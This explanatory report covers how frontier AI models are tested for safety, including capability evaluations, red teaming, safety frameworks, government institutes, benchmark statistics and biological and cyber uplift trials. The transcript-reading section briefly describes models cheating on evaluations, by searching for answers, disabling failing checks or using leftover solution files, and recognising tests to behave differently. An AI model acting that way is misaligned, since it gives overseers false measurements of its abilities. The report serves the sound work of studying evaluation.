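# How frontier AI models are tested for safety, and why the methods and the access differ

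## What frontier AI testing consists of and who does it

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the latest versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini. Testers examine what these models can do, what harm they could help people cause, and whether the safeguards against that harm work. The companies that build the models run most of the tests. Independent organisations and government institutes run others, usually under a voluntary agreement with the company.

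The US government has largely left the AI industry to police itself. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI companies and institutes have therefore developed their own tests, and two sets of results may not measure the same thing.

### One model on its way to release

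On September 1, 2026, the American company Anthropic published its test results for a new model with two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 200 pages long and covers the process from training to release.

In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, the company turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Anthropic saves copies of the model during training, called "snapshots", and tests several of them. One is a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour, such as training to refuse or a filter on outputs. Testers want this version because a model that refuses a question about viruses gets no points for it, so its score is a poor measure of what it knows. However, the helpful-only version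 differs slightly from the model the company releases. Several of the biology scores for Mythos 5.1 come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic considers representative.

The first tool is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do on a defined set of tasks. One of Anthropic's evaluations consists of virology questions that include images. Human experts averaged 0.221 on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer tasks that involve planning how to obtain a dangerous virus. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the score worth noting on those tasks.

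Testing also includes red teaming, which means deliberate attempts, by people or programs, to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) distinguishes red teams, which look at a system as an adversary would, from evaluations, which produce numbers that others can easily replicate. In practice, people use the term more loosely. Anthropic's outside experts in biology and chemistry generally worked with the helpful-only version, so they had few safeguards to defeat. They developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rated its uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. The biologists' median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model on a par with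 a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

Companies use safety frameworks to turn this evidence into decisions. These are published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do at given results. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. It has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known kind of weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists whom a team would need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as over the lower threshold and judged it, "with some uncertainty", to be short of the higher. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. No single score settled this.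 The decision on the higher threshold in particular depended on judgements about Mythos 5.1's weak original ideas and its tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

Outsiders also tested the model under pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before the public can use it. METR (2026), an American non-profit that studies how well AI systems carry out long and difficult work, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 through a remote connection. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. The agreement was unpaid. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR had no stake in the launch, so this was a real check, but it depended heavily on what Anthropic chose to share.

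Outside testers may also see a model well before it is finished. METR (2026) dated its observations on the next version, Mythos 5.2, to September 23, nearly seven weeks before the November 9 release. Elsewhere, METR calls the snapshot it examined "Model 3 Early".

Companies compile the results for the public in a model report, often called a system card or model card. Anthropic publishes one with each release and periodically publishes a broader risk report on all its models. In 2023, the UK government recommended that companies start testing before they train a model, by evaluating its predecessors, and repeat their evaluations at regular intervals after release.

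### The model and the system around it

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds) but different safeguards. Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the same arrangement for the next version.

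A test of the model measures what the weights can do, while a test of the system measures what a user can get from the finished product, with its filters, standing instructions, tools and rules about who may log in. The system can be safer or riskier than the model alone. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 inside its claude.ai website, the safety instructions there improved how the model handled harmful requests. Tools can have the opposite effect, and the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the UK government's testing body of its first year, lists web search and links to other software among the additions that can justify testing a released system again.

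Which test matters depends on the danger. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads published ones, can run the model without the company's filters, so the bare model is the right thing to test for those cases. An ordinary subscriber only uses the full system, filters included. In the interview *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight, a former adviser at the US government's institute, argued that testers should stop treating an evaluation of the underlying model as a guarantee of safety further downstream, because safety depends on who uses the model and for what. Her argument is persuasive for harms that vary with the setting, such as bad medical advice, but less so for weapons, where much of the worry is about what the weights contain.

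The distinction also affects how much access an outside tester needs. The UK government has pointed out that a red team can't find all the flaws in a product's defences without access to all the parts. But a company has reason to keep the details of its filters from people who might leak them.

### Who tests, and what they want from it

Developers test their models to decide when to release them, to whom and with which safeguards. They have the fullest access to the models and the most staff who know them, but they also have a stake in the results because they have a product to release.

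Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its claims, often investigate their own questions. In its report on Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, METR (2026) asked whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at the company, and said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A developer can still use such work as evidence of compliance. Anthropic cited METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own conclusion that the risk from automated AI research remained low. Both statements can be true, but METR's involvement does not by itself mean that a model has passed a safety test.

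Some governments have institutes that test advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) aims to give governments an empirical understanding of the technology, check companies' claims and help them fix weaknesses. It can use secret information about threats that no company has. It does not certify models as safe because it considers the science too young. Its American counterpart focuses more on commerce and national interests. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The statement also assigned it to compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for hidden backdoors in the adversaries' systems.

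Standards bodies and regulators mostly don't run the tests. Standards bodies want written methods that different laboratories can repeat. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute, helps industry write voluntary standards. Regulators want evidence that companies have met their legal duties. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for this purpose, covering a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The distinction between institutes and regulators is not always clear. In 2025, Knight told Frazier and colleagues that the EU AI Office was the only regulator among ten government institutes or similar offices. Knight also said that South Korea's institute would evaluate models under a new law but leave enforcement to others.

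### From Bletchley to the new names

The present arrangement dates from the autumn of 2023. On October 27, the UK government published *Emerging processes*, a list of nine practices for frontier companies. Many leading companies had already committed to six of them in July, including model evaluation and red teaming. The government described the paper as a guide to what good policy might look like and did not require companies to follow it.

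A week later it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records what ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or company divisions agreed there about testing; China is not listed. Developers accepted responsibility for devising and running safety tests. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries", and planned to work towards shared methods and eventually shared standards. This wording gave the leading role to the few states with frontier developers, although it reserved the right of other governments to protect their own citizens. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and in a statement to Parliament the government welcomed companies' commitments to let the institute test models before release.

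The United States announced its own institute within days and set it up early in 2024, and others followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In November the institutes formed an International Network, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In 2025 the British and American institutes and their international network all dropped "safety" from their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute on February 14. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with instructions to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In December the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*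 announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American centre has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the presidential campaign behind the new term.

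The British institute's remit shrank slightly when its name changed. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that its work would stay the same, and that seems right for weapons and cyberattacks, which the institute had worked on from the start. But in 2023 the government had told Parliament that the institute would explore social harms "including bias and misinformation". The 2025 announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

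### Four ways in which testing differs

Fragmentation here means that institutions differ in what they test, how they test it, what result triggers action, and who may see or run the test. It isn't always a fault, and the AI Security Institute sees great value in several parties attacking the same problem from different angles. The four differences have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

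Institutions can disagree about the same AI model because they test for different things. CAISI's brief includes foreign influence hidden in adversaries' models. Knight found that the institutes in South Korea, Japan and Singapore examine biases and harms specific to their own cultures as well as national security.

Differences in how a test is run are harder to spot, because the test may keep its name. They can arise even within one company. Anthropic updated its software for the virology test with images to suit newer models. Under the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic reasonably does not regard gaps of this size as meaningful, but a ranking of the two models would depend on which version was used.

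Institutions can disagree about what result should trigger action, even when they run the same test and get the same score. They can also change how they apply a threshold after seeing the result. On a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to doubt the test, but another institution could still have chosen to act on the same score.

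Finally, tests differ in who has access to the model. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time before releasing Mythos 5.1. METR had ten business days with the same model and spent them testing its ability to do AI research.

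## How a capability evaluation is run, from question to score

An evaluation protocol sets out the tasks, prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring for a test. Two laboratories can put the same questions to the same model and publish different scores because their protocols differ. Two official documents from 2026 go through these choices in order. NIST, the American standards agency, released the first in January as a draft, AI 800-2, and outlined it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released the second, *Best Practice*, in July as their first joint guidance.

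The July document builds on the American draft, and both concentrate on automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model does the scoring. NIST's draft is for technical staff at any organisation that tests AI. It includes agents (AI systems that use tools over many steps) and devotes a third of its length to analysing and reporting results. The International Network's document is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. It gives more detail on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's ability in a test, but does not cover how to interpret the results. It also leaves out agents, red teaming, judgements by human experts, uplift studies and building new tests, although the Network considers many of the practices useful for agents too. Much frontier safety testing therefore falls outside the guidance, including the expert uplift ratings that Anthropic collected for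 Mythos 5.1.

### The decision and the thing to be measured

Testing starts with a decision that the result will inform. France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time or money to ask what that decision is, who will make it, and which results would change the next step, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The answers affect every later step. A company choosing a model for customer service wants to know how it usually performs, so an average over ordinary questions is enough, while a company deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards wants to know the most that a determined user could get it to do.

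Next, evaluators define the construct, the ability they want to measure. The International Network, which gives the example of answering graduate-level science questions, asks evaluators to define the ability precisely and state what the definition excludes. If the ability has several parts, evaluators should measure them separately.

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. In a list of open problems, NIST points out that people often make claims about a broad ability, such as mathematical reasoning, that don't match what the benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) measures. In safety testing, for example, a high score on written virology questions is direct evidence that a model can answer such questions, but only indirect evidence that it could help someone grow a virus. A related concept, external validity, is whether a result holds outside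 the conditions of the test.

A poor choice of what to measure can spoil a test that is otherwise well run. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, applied NIST's draft guidance to several models that recommended houses to potential buyers, testing them for racial bias and steering. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA and 17 other organisations concluded that the choice of what to measure, and why, had the highest stakes. They want NIST to require tests for discrimination in fields such as housing and lending. They are right that careful statistics can't reveal a harm that no task tests for.

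### Choosing the tasks

The International Network suggests that evaluators survey public benchmarks, then look at the questions themselves. Tasks that are too easy or too hard can't distinguish between models. When the best models all score near the top, evaluators call the benchmark "saturated". A baseline, such as the score of human experts, helps readers tell whether 10% is a good result or a bad one.

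Public benchmarks also have a contamination problem. If the questions and answers are on the internet, a model may have been trained on them and may recall answers it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can solve 55% of a set of tasks unaided but has memorised the answers to a tenth of them, chosen at random. It gets all of that tenth right and 55% of the rest, so its score is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.55, or 59.5%. Contamination is hard to measure in practice because testers outside the company rarely know what was in the training data.

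Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping questions or answers private, but this makes the test harder for outsiders to check. In a paper that AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain their aims and methods openly and withhold only sensitive material, such as datasets on weapons or cyberattacks. Internet access during the test raises a similar problem because a model may find the answers online. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the American draft treats the decision about internet access as particularly consequential.

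Answer keys can be wrong too. Researchers at Princeton studied 14 frontier models over more than 500 benchmark runs and measured, among other things, whether an agent could tell when it was likely to fail. One benchmark, a customer service simulation, contained grading errors, so an agent that was rightly confident could look overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's predictability score improved (Princeton University, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026).

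### Elicitation

A model given only a bare question may score far below what it can do. Testers can improve the prompt, let the model run code, generate several answers and pick the best, or place the model in a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that feeds it information and carries out its actions step by step. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have. A tester who skips this work may call a model safe when a skilled attacker could get much more from it.

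Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they try fifty prompts and report the best score, some of that score is luck, because the winning prompt happened to suit those particular questions. The International Network calls the failure to separate tuning from final scoring one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that don't overlap. Testers explore by hand on perhaps two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the tasks, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

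These proportions are a rule of thumb and work badly for small benchmarks. A 40-task benchmark would leave only 8 to 12 tasks for the final score, too few for a precise result. Testers would need about 130 to 200 tasks to keep 40 for the final score. The Network recognises that the number of tasks in each set matters more than the percentage.

The wording of a prompt can affect the result even when the meaning stays the same. In the Princeton University study, agents often handled technical faults such as timeouts, but failed or acted differently when the researchers reworded an instruction.

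The best recent measurements concern the token budget. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually limit how many a model may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. Every model had the same scaffold and made five separate runs at each task under each of two conditions. After each answer, the model was told whether it was correct in one condition, and only that the answer had been saved in the other. In both conditions it could submit again, up to 999 times.

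| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the experiment | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
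| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

These are averages over the six models, and the gains from larger budgets on the first two benchmarks varied widely among them. FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks. Still, each comparison follows the same runs as they use more tokens, so differences in tasks or prompts can't explain the gains.

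The benefit of raising the token limit depends heavily on where the limit starts. For the two software benchmarks, the table shows almost no benefit from more tokens because testers already allow millions. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the same programme of research and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Both findings can be true, so a laboratory that stops at 1 million tokens will badly underestimate a model whose capability another laboratory measures almost fully at 16 million.

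Larger token budgets keep improving results for longer on cyber tasks than on other tasks. On AISI's suite of short hacking exercises, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. The institute also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made progress over the past year's models look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper.

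The direction of this effect is more certain than the 14-hour figure. In an earlier analysis, AISI had capped usage at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon, and that the longest task would take a person 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour estimate is longer than any task in the suite.

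### Attempts and marking

Testers then run the evaluation, starting with a few tasks to catch faults before they pay for the rest. The International Network recommends recording the exact version of the model, the company serving it, the test code and all the settings. It also recommends established software for this, such as AISI's Inspect. Even with randomness set to zero, a model can give different answers to the same question because of how its provider batches requests, so testers should run each task more than once.

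How they combine the runs can change the score more than anything else. They may report the average success rate, or they may count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, a measure known as pass@k. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails every time with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Its chance of at least one success is therefore

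1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 20% chance of success per attempt (p = 0.20) and ten independent attempts (k = 10), the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. So "20%" and "89%" can describe the same model on the same tasks. The 89% matters to a hacker who can try ten times and see at once whether an attack worked, while the 20% matters to someone who must rely on a single answer they can't check.

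The formula applies to a single task, or to a set of tasks that are equally hard for the model. If the model always solves one-fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, its one-attempt average is also 20%, but its ten-attempt score stays at 20%. Most benchmarks lie between these cases. Evaluators can't calculate a ten-attempt score from a one-attempt average alone, which is a good reason to publish results for each task.

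Evaluators also need a way to decide whether each answer is correct. If the answer is code, a program can test it by running it. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use another language model as a judge, with a detailed marking scheme. The judge's mistakes distort the result most when the true score is low. If a judge accepts one wrong answer in ten and makes no other errors, a model that succeeds 5% of the time will score 14.5%, nearly three times its true score. The International Network wants evaluators to compare a judge's marks with those of people on a representative sample. In NFHA's housing test, people checking the raw data by hand caught invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warned that the company behind a judge model may withdraw it, which would leave later evaluators without the same judge.

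When a model submits several answers in one run, evaluators must choose which to mark, even with a perfect judge. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any submission was correct, even when the model could not tell which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Their figures show what a model can reach under generous conditions, and an ordinary user may get less.

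### Reading the transcripts

A score can be wrong even when every answer was marked correctly, so evaluators also read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* begins with this step. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. A model might search for the answers online, disable a failing software check, or find a solution file left in the test environment.

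Other faults lower the score. The model may have refused some questions, misunderstood an instruction or put a correct answer in the wrong format. Its provider may have served a compressed version that performs worse than the original. The International Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's own figures and looking into any large gap. If there are too many transcripts to read, another model can scan them for signs of cheating or refusal, but people should check a sample of its findings. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

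Transcripts can show how a model fails as well as how often. The Princeton University researchers used a model to check the customer service transcripts against a list of rules and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model tested. A pass rate would not have shown this, because it counts a wrongly charged customer and a badly formatted reply as the same failure.

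### How much a score could vary by chance

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that testers could have chosen. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, with one attempt at each, the usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a model solves 22 of 40 tasks, so its score, p, is 0.55. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45/40), or about 7.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from about 40% to about 70%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks. This method treats the tasks as independent, and it is unreliable for very small samples or scores near 0% or 100%.

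As Princeton University relates, the American draft distinguishes two sources of variation: a model answers the same question differently from one run to the next, and another sample of questions would have been harder or easier. Repeating the runs reduces only the variation between runs. If testers make m attempts at each task and average the results, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

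V/n + W/(nm)

where V is how much the model's chance of success varies from task to task, and W is the average variance of a single attempt at a task. With one attempt per task, this adds up to p(1 − p)/n, as before. With more attempts, the part with W shrinks and the part with V stays. Five attempts at each of 40 tasks are therefore not worth as much as 200 different tasks, and an evaluator who puts n = 200 into the simple formula will usually claim too much precision.

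NIST used more elaborate statistical models, which also estimate how hard each question is, to analyse the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Researchers at Princeton University want evaluators to also report whether a model fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. Two agents can both succeed 70% of the time, but people can work around failures much more easily when they always occur on the same tasks. The researchers found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

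Two laboratories can report different scores for the same model without either making a mistake. Suppose Laboratory A gives a model one attempt at each of 40 tasks, and the model solves 22, for a score of 55%. Laboratory B uses the same tasks but allows three attempts and counts any success. B should expect a score of about 1 − 0.45³, or 91%, if the tasks are equally hard for the model, but it will also get 55% if the model succeeds every time on some tasks and never on the others. Testing more tasks would not close the gap, because A measures how often the model succeeds on a single attempt, while B measures how often it succeeds at least once in three.

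Suppose Laboratory C allows one attempt, as A does, but draws 40 different tasks of the same kind. The model solves 17, and C publishes 42.5%. Chance alone could easily produce the 12.5-point gap between this score and A's 55%, because the standard error of the difference is about 11 points. Using more tasks would reduce that error. A reader who sees only "55%", "91%" and "42.5%" can't tell which gap comes from the method and which from chance.

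### What should be the same for every model

The International Network separates scoring a model's outputs from elicitation, which is how evaluators get the model to produce them. Evaluators should always use the same criteria, marking scheme and graders, because otherwise a difference in results may only reflect how the answers were judged. Elicitation may need to differ, because evaluators learn little about what a model could do with a good prompt from one that works badly on it. They should use one fixed prompt if they want to know how models respond to it, but look for the conditions that suit each model if they want to know what it is capable of.

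A model's score can depend heavily on the harness used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 tests general ability rather than safety, using unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for the model with the organisation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The model scored 99.9% with an adapter suited to OpenAI's system. The adapter preserved the model's internal reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6.

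The harness also changed the effect of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. On the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at both. The full test on the standard harness also cost less at maximum effort, about $26,000 compared with $48,000 at medium, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

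The adapter supplied no solutions and only let the model keep its own earlier work, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the software for the higher result. The standard harness score of 62.7% is also a real result, and it is fairer for comparing models that all use that harness. The higher score is more relevant to a decision about danger, because a capable attacker would use whatever setup worked best. A developer is likely to know that setup before an outside tester does, so an outside test with a standard harness may understate the risk.

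The line between scoring and elicitation is not always clear. The number of attempts affects both how a model reaches an answer and how testers calculate its score, and the International Network discusses it under both headings. Feedback also blurs the line. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it did not. The marking was identical, but with feedback the model could use the marks to guide its search. Two laboratories using the same grader could therefore report scores that differ by that much if only one gives the model feedback.

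McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve that shows the score at each token budget, and comparing old and new models over the same range of budgets. Such curves let readers compare two laboratories' results at any budget both covered, if the laboratories also used the same tools, number of attempts and feedback. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and treats a score that is still rising at the largest budget as a lower bound.

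## Tests for biological, cyber and autonomy risks

Most developers and institutes that test frontier models look for the same three dangerous capabilities: helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing long tasks without supervision, including research that produces stronger AI. For each capability, testers have quick tests that software can mark and slower tests that come closer to the real danger. The slower tests need laboratories, simulated computer networks or human participants, so their results are scarcer and often describe older models.

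AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing and covers models released up to October 2025. Stronger models have come out since, so its figures show the trend better than they show what today's models can do.

### From biology questions to protocols

AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. Experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, models did much worse than the experts in 2022 but overtook them in early 2024. By 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% in biology, about 1.6 times the experts' score.

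Laboratory work requires a full procedure rather than a single answer, so AISI also asks models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Two grading models mark each protocol from 1 to 10. A mark below 5 means at least one essential part is missing and the experiment would fail. Because a grading model could give a high mark to a protocol that only looks right, AISI checked the marks by trying out selected protocols in a laboratory. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024.

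AISI also tests whether models can identify why an experiment failed. On written biology questions of this kind, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher. A harder version adds pictures, such as bacterial colonies in a dish, and words the questions as a beginner would. Until mid-2025, models did far worse on these than a PhD student would, but some then overtook the experts.

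Models did less well when they had to carry out a longer task themselves. AISI asked agents to design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA that genetic engineers use. The agents could find the parts in online databases. But they struggled to finish a design, for example because they joined the parts in the wrong order, and testing each step separately would not have revealed this.

### Trials with people

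None of these tests measures how much a model helps a person. Uplift does, and the simplest way to calculate it is

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with ordinary tools

where ordinary tools include search engines, textbooks and standard software. Suppose researchers divide 200 beginners at random into two groups of 100. Twelve people in the internet-only group write a workable protocol, and so do 27 in the group that also has the model. The uplift is 27% − 12%, or 15 percentage points.

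Researchers also report the same result as a ratio. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, divide the success rate with the model by the rate without it, which gives 2.25 here. Medical researchers often compare odds, the number of successes per failure, and the odds in this example are 2.7 times as high with the model. A ratio can make a tiny risk look large, since a rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only two percentage points. If people succeed only with the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has given people a new ability, although it could easily happen by chance in a small group.

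Small trials are a common problem. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about 4 to 26 points. With 16 people in each group and the same success rates, it would run from about −12 to 42, so the researchers could not rule out that the model made no difference.

AISI ran a controlled trial in which people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a virology procedure, some with frontier models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with models, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. In a simple comparison of two groups, an interval that narrow requires more than 200 independent protocols, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

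The odds ratio of 4.7 compares odds, so it does not mean that people were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, this ratio would put the other group at 34%, an uplift of 24 points. If 50% had succeeded, the other group would be at 82%, an uplift of 32 points. The odds ratio alone therefore isn't enough to work out how many more people could write such a protocol.

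Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying it out. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, beginners with a language model completed difficult hands-on tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups, because determined people may both ask the model more questions and do better work.

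Anthropic also studies people using its models. Its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview covers one uplift trial on virology protocols and another on catastrophic biology scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise with Mythos 5.2, released in November, that had two scenarios with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in the scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 14 in the one on rare earths said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

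These figures compare people's work using the model with their guesses about working without it, while AISI measured what a second group did without it. People who have just used a helpful tool may overestimate how much they needed it. The quality of the work is better evidence, and no report from these exercises has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and running analyses, but it overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not crossed the higher biological threshold, but wants the company to say what score would have crossed it.

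Question sets can't replace trials like these. The questions are already written, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and then do the physical work. Question sets also don't measure what the same person could have found with a search engine. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the human experts' average on virology questions with images, yet people working with its successor still produced plans that graders considered barely feasible. The exercise was harder than the questions, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but a decision based only on the questions would have relied on the more alarming score. Question scores can also understate the risk, because people may correct a model's mistakes and get further with it than it would get alone.

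Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Without the model-alone condition, researchers can't tell whether people contributed anything or just copied the model's answers. Most published trials don't meet this standard. Vaccaro and colleagues found that studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had too few participants, lacked control conditions or used methods too different to compare.

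They also want trials to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Researchers who find no significant difference should test whether the uplift is small enough to be safe, because a small trial may miss a real danger.

The main objection to human trials is that they take months, and the company may have released another model by then. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier trials to estimate how uplift rises with benchmark scores. Testers could then predict the uplift from each new model and run a new trial when the prediction is worrying. This would save time when models are similar. It is less likely to work for a model with a new kind of ability, when a mistake would do the most harm, and it can't work with saturated benchmarks.

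### From hacking puzzles to simulated networks

The basic cyber test is a "capture the flag" challenge. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to reach it. Software can check the flag immediately, so testers can run hundreds of attempts without checking each one by hand.

AISI sorts its challenges by how much experience a person would need to solve them. In late 2023, models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice-level challenges, which require less than a year's experience. By 2025, the best models averaged 50%, and AISI had tested the first model to solve any expert-level challenge, which usually requires more than ten years' experience. Models' time horizon, the length of task they can complete half the time, rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimates that it doubles every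 eight months or less.

These scores depend on how well the testers equip the model. After AISI spent two weeks improving one agent's tools and instructions, the agent's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 points. The agent also needed only about 13% as many tokens as before to reach a 25% success rate.

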